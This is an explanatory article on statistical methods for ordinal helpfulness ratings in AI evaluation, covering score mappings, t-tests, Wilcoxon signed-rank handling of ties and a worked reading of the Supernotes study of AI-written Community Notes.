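# Analysing ordinal helpfulness ratings in AI evaluation: scores, Wilcoxon tests and mixed-effects models

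## What a helpfulness rating is and how a rating study is built

A helpfulness rating is a person's judgement of how useful a text is, chosen from a few ordered categories such as "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "helpful". Researchers and developers collect these ratings to find out whether one AI model writes better answers or summaries than another, or than people do. Because the answers are words and most statistical methods work on numbers, some analysts give each category a number and compare averages. Others use only the order of the answers, model the probability of each category, or ask readers which of two texts they prefer instead of asking for a rating. These methods rest on different assumptions, and psychologists and statisticians have argued over them since the 1940s.

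### Likert items and Likert scales

The American social psychologist Rensis Likert proposed this rating format in 1932 to measure attitudes. A Likert item is one question or statement that people answer in ordered categories, for example "The note is written in clear language", with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale is the sum or average of several such items. The sum of five items, each scored from 1 to 5, runs from 5 to 25.

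Many people use "Likert scale" for both a single question and a sum of several. Sullivan and Artino (2013), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, apply it to a single question with five or seven options. Ferrando, Morales-Vives and colleagues (2025), in *Likert Scales*, object that a single item is not a scale and that Likert himself did not take individual items very seriously. Each answer partly reflects what the researcher wants to measure and partly reflects error and the quirks of that question. Some of the error cancels when answers are summed. With a single three-option question, no error cancels and only three values are possible, so advice that holds for a sum of ten items may not apply.

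A helpfulness question also differs a little from Likert's agree-or-disagree format, because it asks about an amount. Ferrando and colleagues call such a measure unipolar, which means its low end indicates only that the quality is absent. So "not helpful" covers both a note that adds nothing and one that misleads, and no later analysis can separate the two.

### Ordinal and interval measurement

The argument over averaging usually starts from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was answering a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured. He proposed calling any assignment of numerals by rule "measurement" and sorting scales by how freely the numerals can be changed without losing what they represent.

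Stevens distinguished four levels of measurement. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, statements like "twice as long" make sense. The dispute about ratings concerns the two levels between these. An ordinal scale has an order, but the distances between its steps are unknown. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. His example is temperature. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86.

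Researchers may replace each value *x* on an interval scale only with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, but they may transform ordinal values with any function that preserves their order. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates Stevens's rule as using only statistics that do not depend on which permitted numbering the researcher chose.

A made-up example shows why the mean fails this test. Ten people rate note A, and all answer "somewhat helpful". Ten people rate note B; four answer "helpful" and six "not helpful". With scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, A has a mean of 0.5 and B a mean of 0.4. Changing the middle score to 0.3 keeps the categories in the same order, but A's mean drops to 0.3 while B's stays at 0.4, so B now has the higher mean. The median answer is "somewhat helpful" for A and "not helpful" for B with either set of scores.

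Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, means "ought not to be used" with ordinal scales, but he granted that using them often led to fruitful results and that a ban would probably do no good. He warned that the mean is in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Statisticians have resisted the strict rule more than he did. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who build Stevens's categories into statistical software ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis.

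Averaging ratings assumes that equal differences in score stand for equal differences in helpfulness, which is called the interval assumption. With the 0, 0.5, 1 scoring, moving a reader's rating from "not helpful" to "somewhat helpful" counts exactly as much as moving it from "somewhat helpful" to "helpful". The wording of the categories does not guarantee that these two steps are equal.

### Systems, items and raters

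Besides its questions, a rating study has systems, items and raters. The systems are the models or methods being compared, and one of them may be human writers. The items are the prompts, posts or documents for which each system produces an output. (A "Likert item" is a question, but "item" alone will mean a prompt, post or document.) The raters are the people who judge the outputs.

*PANEL* (2026) describes an open-source web platform for running rating studies and covers the common designs. Participants may rate outputs one at a time, drawn from several systems in a balanced or random order. Alternatively, each participant may see outputs from only one system, or see two outputs for the same prompt side by side. The platform also uses attention questions to catch careless work, and it flags participants who finish implausibly fast or give the same answer to every question.

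For the analysis, the main distinction is between paired and unpaired designs. In a paired design, the same rater rates both systems' outputs for the same item. In an unpaired design, different people rate the two systems, or the same people rate them on different items. Suppose Ann calls nearly everything "helpful" and Ben almost nothing. If Ann rates only system A and Ben only system B, A looks better whatever its merits. If both rate both systems on the same items, each person's habits affect the two ratings alike, so subtracting one rating from the other removes much of the effect. A drawback of pairing is that a rater who has just read one answer may judge the other against it.

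### P-values, false positives and power

Suppose ten people each read two notes and choose the more helpful one, and nine choose note A. If readers in general had no preference (the null hypothesis), each choice would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would turn up in about 2.1% of such studies. The p-value is therefore 0.021. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) defines a p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, given that the null hypothesis is true.

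A p-value of 0.021 does not mean that "no preference" has a 2.1% chance of being true. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read such results. The studies had more than 15,000 participants in total, and misreadings of this kind appeared in every group.

Analysts usually set a significance level in advance, often 0.05, and call a result significant if its p-value is below that level. The level limits the false-positive rate, or Type I error rate, which is how often a test gives a significant result when there is no difference. Across many studies of two equally good notes, no more than 5% should be significant. In the ten-reader study the actual rate is 2.1%, because only splits of nine to one or ten to nil are significant. An eight-to-two split has a p-value of 0.11.

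A test's power is how often it detects a real difference of a given size. If three readers in four truly prefer note A, a study with ten readers finds a significant result only about 24% of the time. With thirty readers the figure is about 80%, a common target. In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), the researchers simulated studies of different sizes and settled on 80 participants as the minimum for adequate power in the human evaluation. The real study had 106, who made 3,180 judgements. A power figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success. In these simulations, success meant recovering a stable ranking of the systems rather than getting a p-value below 0.05.

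All these calculations depend on assumptions that are easy to forget. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it, including unstated ones. The coin-toss calculation assumes that ten separate people choose once each. If two people had made five choices each, the arithmetic would still give 0.021, but the number would no longer mean the same thing. The paper extends the warning to "non-parametric" methods, which include rank tests, because these also depend on random sampling or random assignment.

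### The Supernotes study

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Users write short notes on posts that may mislead, other users rate the notes, and the platform displays a note under the post once raters with differing views find it helpful. For 91% of the posts with at least one proposed note, no note gathers enough support to be displayed. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write many candidate notes for such posts, each combining several of the notes users had already proposed. A second model, which they had trained on 2.1 million past ratings, then predicted how a varied group of raters would respond to each candidate, and the one with the best predicted response became the "Supernote". At the ACM Web Conference in April 2025, De and colleagues reported that readers preferred the Supernotes to the best human-written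 notes.

The experiment behind that result is a good running example because it includes several analyses of the same comparison. The participants were 42 English-speaking adults in the United States, recruited through an online panel. Half described themselves as left-leaning and half as right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts drawn at random from a pool of 100. Under each post were two unlabelled notes in random order. One was the Supernote, and the other was the best existing note, meaning the human-written note that the Community Notes algorithm scored highest at the time. Participants rated each note as "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful", said how far they agreed with five statements about it, and finally chose the more helpful of the two.

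The study compares two systems in a paired design, with posts as the items. Forty-two people each rated both systems on 12 posts, giving 504 pairs, or 1,008 ratings. On average, about five people rated each post.

The choice of posts limits what the result can show. De and colleagues used only posts on which no note had yet reached "helpful" status, since a Supernote would add nothing to the others. They also excluded long posts, posts with videos and posts in other languages. Finally, they required their own prediction model to score the Supernote above the best existing note and above 0.4, the algorithm's threshold for a helpful note. The system would likewise publish only promising notes in practice, but this filter restricts the comparison to posts where the model already predicted that the Supernote would do better. The result is therefore weak evidence about AI-written notes on posts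 in general.

Data from such a study normally go in a table with one row per rating. The rows below are invented, but the layout fits the experiment.

| Rater | Post | Note | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | P17 | Supernote | helpful | 1 |
| R1 | P17 | best existing | somewhat helpful | 0.5 |
| R1 | P58 | Supernote | helpful | 1 |
| R1 | P58 | best existing | helpful | 1 |
| R2 | P17 | Supernote | somewhat helpful | 0.5 |
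| R2 | P17 | best existing | not helpful | 0 |

The six rows form three pairs of neighbouring rows, with differences of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Rater R1 and post P17 each appear in four rows, so the six rows are not independent. The analyst added the last column, and participants never saw any numbers.

### What De and colleagues found

The first analysis was a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. Participants rated the Supernotes higher (p < 0.001).

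De and colleagues then scored the categories 0, 0.5 and 1, the values the Community Notes algorithm uses. The Supernotes averaged 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.722 to 0.788) and the best existing notes 0.58 (0.544 to 0.622). A confidence interval is a range around an estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times and the method's assumptions held, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. A paired t-test, used to test whether the average difference within pairs is zero, again gave p < 0.001.

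Neither test accounts for the same people and posts recurring throughout the data. The team therefore fitted a linear mixed model, a regression on the numeric scores that gives each participant and each post its own baseline. In this model, the Supernotes scored 0.17 higher than the existing notes (p < 0.001). The two averages appear to differ by 0.18 only because they are rounded, since the midpoints of their intervals are 0.172 apart.

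One step on the scale is worth 0.5, so the gap of 0.17 is about a third of a step. If every change were a single step up, about one reader in three would have moved up a category and the rest would have stayed in the same one. The real data surely contain moves in both directions, and we can't tell how many from the average.

In the forced choice, participants picked the Supernote in 75.2% of cases (interval 71% to 79%). De and colleagues had asked for a choice because they suspected that three rating categories were too coarse, and the results support this. Participants who had rated both notes "helpful" still chose the Supernote 68.9% of the time (61% to 76%). A mixed model of the choices estimated the win rate at 0.75 (p < 0.001). Software commonly tests such an estimate against zero, but a test of preference should compare it with one half. The interval from 71% to 79% is well above one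 half.

The team also ran the ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, which gives higher scores to notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. They estimated each participant's viewpoint from that person's ratings of ten additional, divisive notes. The Supernotes scored 0.32 on average (0.31 to 0.33) and the existing notes 0.24 (0.23 to 0.25), with p < 0.001 on a paired t-test. The Supernotes' average was below the 0.4 that the prediction model had forecast for each of them.

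The five statements, on sources, clarity, coverage, context and argumentativeness, were Likert items with five options each. De and colleagues tested each item separately instead of summing them into a scale. The Supernotes did better on all five in signed-rank tests (p < 0.001 for each), and the differences were largest for context and sources.

A smaller follow-up tested whether the prediction model was worth including. Twenty new participants each compared 20 Supernotes, from a set of 40 posts, with a randomly chosen AI-written candidate for the same post. They preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time (interval 57% to 66%), and a mixed model gave an estimate of 0.63. The figure was 62.4% (57% to 68%) when the two texts drew on different human notes and 59.1% (50% to 68%) when they drew on the same ones, where the interval just reaches an even split.

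Every analysis in the main experiment found a difference in the same direction, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The signed-rank test, the t-test and the mixed model all use the same 1,008 ratings, and the forced choices came from the same 42 people judging the same posts, so an unusual group of raters would have biased all the results. The gap was also large, and a large gap can show up even in a flawed analysis. Many comparisons between AI systems involve much smaller gaps, where an analyst has to know what each method assumes and whether the methods could have given different results.

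## Turning categories into numbers and comparing averages

The simplest way to analyse ratings is to give each category a number, average the numbers for each system and test the difference. Likert introduced this kind of scoring as a shortcut. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had already built attitude scales, but his method needed judges to decide how favourable each statement was before anyone could score a questionnaire. Likert left out the judges and numbered the answer categories in order.

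In *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales*, Likert, Roslow and Murphy recall a first test of the shortcut on a scale of attitudes towards war. It had a higher reliability coefficient (a measure of how consistent the results are) than Thurstone's scoring, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated. They then set out to check whether the same held for other Thurstone scales. A high correlation means that both scorings put people in much the same order. It is weak evidence that the steps between categories are equal, because scorings with different steps can correlate almost perfectly. If three categories are equally common, scores of 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.98 with scores of 1, 2 and 4.

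### Score mappings in use

A score mapping is the rule that gives each category its number. Five categories are usually numbered 1 to 5, while Community Notes scores its three categories as 0, 0.5 and 1. Analysts often convert 1-to-5 scores to a range of 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so that a 4 becomes 0.75. Some instead divide the original score by 5, which turns a 4 into 0.8 and the lowest rating into 0.2. This misleads readers who assume that the lowest rating is 0.

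Giving two measures the same range does not give them the same unit. Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*, asked online workers to describe restaurants from either pictures or lists of facts, and had other workers rate the descriptions on six-point scales. A program also scored how closely each description matched the facts, with 1 for a perfect match. The team converted the program's scores to a range of 1 to 6 to compare them with the human ratings. But the program gave "cheap" and "low price" a similarity of only 0.36, which becomes 2.8 out of 6 in a linear conversion. A person rating how informative the description was would be unlikely to mark it down for using one phrase instead of the other.

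Another mapping scores ratings in the top categories 1 and the rest 0, so the average is the proportion of ratings in the top categories. In *DO VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026), nine engineering students judged an automated grader, and six of them (66.7%) rated it "Good" or "Very Good". This mapping requires no assumption about distances between categories. The drawback is that "Good" counts the same as "Very Good", and a middling rating counts the same as the worst one.

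The grader itself converts verbal labels into point deductions. It marks engineering solutions written by vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. A language model checks eight stages of each solution. Each stage starts with 10 points. The checking model labels each error as minor, moderate, major or critical, and the grader deducts 2, 4, 7 or 10 points respectively. A stage cannot score below zero.

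These deductions set how many errors of one severity equal an error of another. Two minor errors take off as many points as one moderate error, two moderate errors take off more than one major error, and five minor errors reduce a stage's score to zero, as one critical error does. Wasiq and colleagues wanted to deduct little for small slips and a lot for conceptual mistakes, and they asked the nine students whether the deductions were right. Five thought so, two found the deduction for minor errors slightly too harsh, one wanted finer steps, and one thought the penalties could be stricter.

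The grader then multiplies each later stage's score by the average score of the stages it depends on, divided by 10. A stage that earned 6 points drops to 3 if those stages averaged 5. Multiplying requires a stronger assumption than averaging does. The scores must form what Stevens called a ratio scale, where 0 means no merit and 5 means half as much merit as 10. The multiplication lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two models tested, from 4.12 out of 10 to 2.87.

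### A paired t-test by hand

Once the ratings are numbers, the usual test for a paired design is the paired t-test. In an invented example, twelve readers each rate notes A and B on the same post, and each rating is scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Rating of A | Rating of B | Readers | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | not helpful | 2 | 1 |
| helpful | somewhat helpful | 5 | 0.5 |
| somewhat helpful | not helpful | 1 | 0.5 |
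| same answer for both | same answer for both | 3 | 0 |
| not helpful | somewhat helpful | 1 | −0.5 |

The test uses only the twelve differences. They add up to 4.5, so the average difference is 4.5 ÷ 12 = 0.375.

To judge whether 0.375 is large, the analyst needs to know how much the differences vary from reader to reader. Subtracting 0.375 from each difference, squaring the results and adding them up gives 2.0625. Dividing by 11, one less than the number of readers, gives 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.433. The average of twelve differences varies less than a single difference by a factor of √12, so its standard error is 0.433 ÷ √12 = 0.125.

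The t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

*t* = 0.375 ÷ 0.125 = 3.0

With twelve readers, a *t* of 3.0 gives p = 0.012, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.65. The data favour note A, but its lead could be anything from a fifth of a step to more than a full step.

### Rescaling and respacing

Scoring the categories 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 0.5 and 1 doubles every difference in the table. The average difference becomes 0.75 and the standard error 0.25, so *t* is still 3.0. Any change from *x* to *ax* + *b* with a positive *a* also leaves *t* the same. Subtracting one score from the other removes *b*, and *a* multiplies both the average difference and its standard error, so it cancels in the division. A t-test therefore gives the same result whether the scores run from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1, and whether they are divided by 4 or by 5.

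Moving the middle score relative to the other two is different. The next table keeps "not helpful" at 0 and "helpful" at 1.

| Score for "somewhat helpful" | Average difference | *t* | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 3.80 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 3.00 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.74 | 0.11 |

The twelve readers gave the same answers in every row, but the result is significant at the 0.05 level only in the first two. Most of A's advantage comes from the five readers who called A "helpful" and B "somewhat helpful". When "somewhat helpful" is worth 0.8, each of them contributes only 0.2, while the one reader who preferred B contributes −0.8. Note A has the higher average in all three rows, but with other data a new spacing can reverse the order, as with the two notes in the example on Stevens's rule.

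### What the middle score means

The middle score decides how much weight each of two simpler comparisons gets. In the twelve-reader example, seven more readers call A "helpful" than call B "helpful", a lead of 58 percentage points. Only two more rate A as at least "somewhat helpful", a lead of 17 points. If the middle score is *m*, the difference in averages is

(1 − *m*) × (lead in "helpful") + *m* × (lead in "at least somewhat helpful").

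When *m* is 0.5, the two leads count equally, so the difference in mean scores is the average of 58 and 17 percentage points, or 0.375, as in the t-test. Raising *m* gives more weight to avoiding rejection and less to winning full approval.

When the three ratings are scored 0, 0.5 and 1, two "somewhat helpful" answers count the same as one "helpful" and one "not helpful". An analyst can mean this in two ways, one of which is the interval assumption, a claim about psychology that could be false.

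The other is a decision about value. Football leagues used to give two points for a win and one for a draw, and most now give three and one. They reduced a draw from half the value of a win to a third because they wanted to reward winning more, not because they thought the old rule had mismeasured the matches. In the same way, a platform can decide that a partly helpful note is worth half a helpful one, because of what such notes do for its users. It can do this without making an interval assumption about anyone's mind. Critics can still call the decision a bad policy, for example if a note that half the readers reject does more harm than one that everybody finds passable.

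Scoring the categories −1, 0 and 1 instead of 0, 0.5 and 1 doesn't change the comparison, because it only doubles the scores and shifts them down by 1. An analyst who wants to penalise bad notes more heavily could use −2, 0 and 1, which doubles the gap between the middle and bottom categories. This is equivalent to raising the middle score from 0.5 to 0.67 on the 0-to-1 range.

De and colleagues took their scores from the platform their notes were meant for, so their averages can be compared under that platform's rule. But whether readers found the Supernotes more helpful by that amount depends on the psychological claim.

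### The case for averaging

Defenders of averaging rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values come close to a normal, bell-shaped curve even when the values themselves do not. A t-test on a large sample mainly needs the average to be close to normal. Suppose 60% of readers would call a note "helpful", 30% "somewhat helpful" and 10% "not helpful". Individual ratings then take only three values and pile up at the top. Their skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a normal curve, is −0.99. It shrinks to −0.20 for the average of 25 independent ratings and to −0.10 for the average of 100.

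Unlike incomes or waiting times, scores between 0 and 1 cannot include extreme outliers, so no single reader can move the average far. In a paired design, the differences also tend to be less skewed than the ratings. If readers respond to the two notes in the same way, positive and negative differences are equally likely, however skewed the ratings are.

Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, cite computer simulations of the F-test, which extends the comparison of two averages to several groups. They conclude that the only departure from the test's assumptions that would bias it is an extreme difference in how much the groups vary. A paired t-test avoids that problem because it uses a single set of differences. Sullivan and Artino accept t-tests for Likert data based on a review by Geoff Norman, a medical education researcher,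 who used real and simulated data. Simulations with few raters, skewed ratings or several ratings from each rater are a harder test of the t-test.

All of this concerns whether the p-value is right, which is a separate question from whether the steps between categories are equal. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) makes the general point that statistical tests rarely assume anything about the level of measurement. In the twelve-reader example, a t-test with "somewhat helpful" at 0.8 is as legitimate as one with it at 0.5, though the two test different averages. The paper therefore advises researchers to check a test's statistical assumptions instead of using only the analyses Stevens allowed. It adds that the level of measurement can still affect whether those assumptions hold; three-category ratings, for instance, can never be exactly normal.

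Averages are also easy to read and combine. The difference between two averages equals the average difference, which is not true of medians, and results from several posts can be pooled into one figure. But Sullivan and Artino, who accept the tests, think means often describe ratings poorly. When answers cluster at both ends, the mean falls in the middle, where hardly anyone answered. They suggest showing how many people chose each category and see little use in a mean reported to two decimal places.

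Different sets of ratings can have the same mean, and the difference might well matter to a platform. The Supernotes' average of 0.76 could come from 52% "helpful" and 48% "somewhat helpful" ratings, or from 76% "helpful" and 24% "not helpful".

The last argument applies only to sums of several items. Carifio and Perla argue that a multi-item Likert scale yields interval data even if its individual items do not, particularly when it has at least eight reasonably related items. They compare items to atoms and scales to molecules, which have properties their atoms lack. For the claim that the format "produces empirically interval data", they cite two 1970s studies by Carifio on vocational or educational preferences.

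Summing helps when the spacing between categories differs across items. If the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is large on one item and small on another, the total moves more evenly than either item does. But if people are reluctant to choose "strongly agree" whatever the item, summing keeps that distortion. Eight moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" add the same eight points as eight moves from "neutral" to "agree", even if the first eight reflect a much bigger change of opinion.

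### Jamieson's objection

Carifio and Perla were replying to Jamieson's (2004) *Likert Scales: How to (Ab)use Them?*, a two-page commentary that had restarted the argument in medical education. Jamieson writes that, as a newcomer to educational research, she found that textbooks forbade means for ordinal data while published papers used them freely, usually without defending the choice. She objects that the numbers stand for words, which cannot be added and divided. Paraphrasing Kuzon and colleagues, she says the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half", even if they are coded as 2 and 3. She recommends medians, counts per category and tests that do not assume interval data. She adds that students' ratings are often skewed or split into two clusters, so a t-test may be doubtful even for someone who accepts that the steps between categories are equal.

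Carifio and Perla reply that she confuses single items with scales, ignores decades of simulations and would have researchers use weaker tests that miss small effects. They have a case about scales. But they also write that analysing one item on its own, as most helpfulness studies do, "should only occur very rarely", which is close to her view.

AI researchers have used this defence without meeting its main condition. Novikova and colleagues justified using means by quoting Carifio and Perla's phrase "perfectly appropriate" and Norman's assurance that researchers can have "no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Yet they measured informativeness, naturalness and phrasing with one question each. Averaging over many raters makes the mean more precise and its distribution closer to normal, but the mean still comes from one question, not a sum of eight. Norman's argument does apply to their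 tests, because it concerns how the tests behave rather than what a sum of items measures.

Jamieson repeats a test from an earlier article by Knapp, that anyone who treats a score of 3 as interval data should be able to answer the question "3 what?" If the helpfulness scores were chosen as a policy, the answer is points under that policy, and an average of 0.75 can be read like a football team's average of 1.8 points per match. An analyst who means units of helpfulness as readers feel it cannot answer the question, because a single three-category rating doesn't establish such a unit.

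## Testing with ranks: the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Researchers who share Jamieson's objection to averaging usually turn to rank tests, which replace each score with its place in an ordering. If one rating from each of the three categories is ordered from worst to best, the ranks are 1, 2 and 3 whether the analyst scored the categories 0, 0.5 and 1 or 0, 0.9 and 1. These ranks meet Stevens's criterion for ordinal data because they stay the same under any renumbering that keeps the order.

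Frank Wilcoxon introduced the two best-known rank tests in his 1945 paper *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*. The rank-sum test is for unpaired data, and the signed-rank test is for paired data, which yield a series of positive and negative differences. De and colleagues used the signed-rank test for their first comparison of Supernotes with existing notes.

The *Significance* article *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non parametric path* describes the usual trade-off. Rank methods are safer when the data break the assumptions of other methods, but somewhat less efficient because they use ranks instead of the observed values. That loss matters less for ratings than for weights or times, since a three-category rating contains little information about size. A bigger problem for ratings is that the signed-rank test uses more than the order of the categories.

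### The signed-rank test by hand

The twelve readers from the t-test example will do again, with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

In Wilcoxon's version, the analyst drops the zero differences of the three readers who gave both notes the same rating and ranks the other nine from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. The seven differences of 0.5 share ranks 1 to 7, so each gets the average, 4. The two differences of 1 share ranks 8 and 9, so each gets 8.5.

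| Difference (A minus B) | Readers | Rank of each | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 8.5 | 17 |
| +0.5 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to 17 + 24 = 41, and those of the negative differences add up to 4. These sums are usually written W+ and W−, and together they always equal *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 45 when *n* is 9.

If readers lean towards neither note and answer independently, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the nine signs have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. The p-value is the share of these patterns with rank sums at least as lopsided as 41 to 4. B's rank sum is 4 or less only if there are no negative differences (one pattern) or a single negative difference of 0.5 (seven patterns). Eight more patterns are at least as lopsided in B's favour, so p = 16/512 = 0.031.

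Saint Louis University's *Rank Based Tests* lists all 32 possible patterns of signs for a sample of five measurements. Six are at least as extreme as the data, so p is 6/32, or 0.19. Even if all five differences had the same sign, p would be 2/32, or 0.06. A study therefore needs at least six non-zero differences before this test can give a p-value below 0.05.

For larger samples, software usually replaces the counting with a normal approximation. Under the null hypothesis, each rank *r* has an even chance of going into W+, so it adds *r*/2 to the expected value and *r*²/4 to the variance. Here the expected value is 22.5, half the total. The variance is (7 × 4² + 2 × 8.5²)/4 = 64.1. Textbooks write the same variance as

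*n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/24 − Σ(*t*³ − *t*)/48,

where *t* is the number of differences that share a rank. The first term is 71.25 and the second, the correction for ties, is 7.125. The test statistic is

*z* = (41 − 22.5)/√64.1 = 2.31,

which gives p = 0.021. Some programs first move W+ half a unit towards its expected value, which raises p to 0.025. Both figures are below the exact 0.031, so with so few differences it is better to count patterns.

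The paired t-test gave p = 0.012 for the same readers. The two tests resemble each other because they weight the differences similarly. A t-test on scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 counts a two-step difference exactly twice as much as a one-step difference, while the signed-rank test counts it 8.5/4 = 2.1 times as much. The signed-rank test still uses numerical weights, but they depend on how many differences of each size the data contain. With *a* one-step and *b* two-step differences, the ratio is (2*a* + *b* + 1)/(*a* + 1), which is close to 2 when two-step differences are rare and 2.9 when there are twenty of each.

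### An effect size for the signed-rank test

A p-value mixes the size of a difference with the size of the sample, so analysts often add the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation:

(W+ − W−)/(W+ + W−) = (41 − 4)/45 = 0.82.

It runs from −1, when every difference favours B, to 1, when every difference favours A. A value of 0 means the two rank sums are equal.

The figure of 0.82 sounds impressive partly because it leaves out people who gave both notes the same rating. A hundred more such people would not change it, so it makes sense only alongside the number of tied pairs. De and colleagues report a p-value for their signed-rank test but no rank sums, effect size or count of ties, so readers cannot tell how many of the 504 pairs the test used.

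### Zero differences

Derrick and White point out in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question* that a large proportion of tied pairs (zero differences) is not unusual when there are so few possible answers. Suppose each of two notes gets 60% "helpful", 30% "somewhat helpful" and 10% "not helpful" ratings. Even if a reader's two ratings were unrelated, 46% of pairs would be ties. The two ratings are usually related, because a generous reader is generous to both notes, which raises the share of ties.

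Wilcoxon recommended dropping zero differences. A McGill slide deck, *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test (and why we drop the zeros)*, teaches this version, and the widely used Python library SciPy follows it by default. A zero favours neither side, so dropping it seems to lose no information about direction.

In 1959 the statistician John Pratt showed that dropping zeros can produce an absurd result. His example has thirteen differences: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. With the zero dropped, the single negative difference has rank 12 and p is 0.034. Subtracting 0.5 from every difference should weaken the evidence for a positive effect. But the zero becomes −0.5 and is now ranked, so the negative ranks are 1 and 13, and p falls to 0.027 even though every difference is smaller.

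Pratt's remedy is to rank the zeros with the other differences and drop them only when summing the ranks. The p-value for his thirteen differences then rises from 0.024 before the subtraction to 0.027 after it, as it should. A University of Minnesota course page gives a simpler argument for the same method, which is that zeros should get the smallest ranks because zero is smaller in absolute value than any other number.

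In Pratt's version, the three zeros among the twelve readers take ranks 1 to 3. The one-step differences then have rank 7 and the two-step differences 11.5, so W+ is 65 and W− is 7. The exact p-value is still 0.031, but the normal approximation gives 0.019 instead of 0.021. A two-step difference now counts only 1.6 times as much as a one-step difference. With fifty tied readers instead of three, it would count 1.08 times as much. So when very many readers rate the two notes equally, Pratt's version is almost the same as counting how many readers preferred each note.

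Conover (1973), in *On methods of handling ties in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, compared the efficiency of the two versions in large samples and found that each is better in some situations. Derrick and White describe a third option, also from Pratt, which adds a small random number, positive or negative, to each zero. This keeps every pair in the test, but two analysts with the same data can get different p-values. Different software can also give different p-values for the same data, because JMP adjusts for zeros by Pratt's method, according to its page *Wilcoxon signed rank test*, while SciPy drops them by default.

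### What a significant result means

The signed-rank test is not, in general, a comparison of medians, though introductions often describe it as one. Bookdown's *Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test*, for example, gives the null hypothesis as "equality of medians". This description is badly misleading with short scales.

Suppose 100 readers rate two notes. Sixty call both "somewhat helpful". Thirty call the new note "helpful" and the old one "somewhat helpful", and ten do the reverse. The median rating is "somewhat helpful" for both notes, and the median difference is zero. The signed-rank test still gives p = 0.002, which is right because 30 readers rated the new note higher and only 10 rated it lower.

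SciPy describes the null hypothesis more accurately: the differences are symmetric about zero. A difference of +0.5, for example, is as likely as one of −0.5. This holds in a paired study if readers respond to both systems' notes in the same way, because swapping the labels "new" and "old" then doesn't change the distribution of differences.

Symmetry can fail without either note being better overall. If 80 readers rate the new note one step higher and 40 rate the old note two steps higher, the average difference is zero, assuming equal steps. The rank sums are 3,240 for the new note and 4,020 for the old one, which slightly favours the old note (p = 0.29), even though twice as many readers preferred the new one. Whether the new note is better depends on how much one strong preference for the old note should count against two mild preferences for the new one, which a statistical test can't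 determine.

### The sign test and the rank-sum test

The sign test counts the positive and negative differences and ignores their sizes. The study in which nine out of ten readers chose note A amounted to a sign test. Among the twelve readers, eight rated A higher and one rated B higher, so p = 0.039. In the example with 80 mild and 40 strong preferences, the result favours the new note, with p below 0.001.

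The sign test uses only which of two ratings is higher, so the choice of score mapping doesn't affect it. However, it counts a move from "not helpful" to "helpful" the same as a move of one category. On a three-category scale, the test loses only the distinction between one step and two, but an analyst who cares about strong dislikes will want to keep that distinction. Bookdown recommends the sign test when the differences are not symmetric. For three or more systems, an analyst can use the Friedman test, which ranks the systems within each rater's ratings and reduces to the sign test when there are only two systems.

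The rank-sum test, or Mann–Whitney test, is for unpaired ratings. It ranks all the ratings together and compares the two systems' rank sums. It suits the two notes from the discussion of Stevens's rule, which have ten ratings each.

| Category | Ratings | Places | Rank of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| not helpful | 6 (all for B) | 1 to 6 | 3.5 |
| somewhat helpful | 10 (all for A) | 7 to 16 | 11.5 |
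| helpful | 4 (all for B) | 17 to 20 | 18.5 |

A's rank sum is 115 and B's is 95, compared with an expected 105 each. After a correction for ties, *z* is 0.82 and p = 0.41. A randomly chosen rating of A is higher than a randomly chosen rating of B 60% of the time. Moving the middle score reversed the order of these notes' means, but it cannot change the rank-sum test, because the test ranks the ratings themselves rather than the differences between them.

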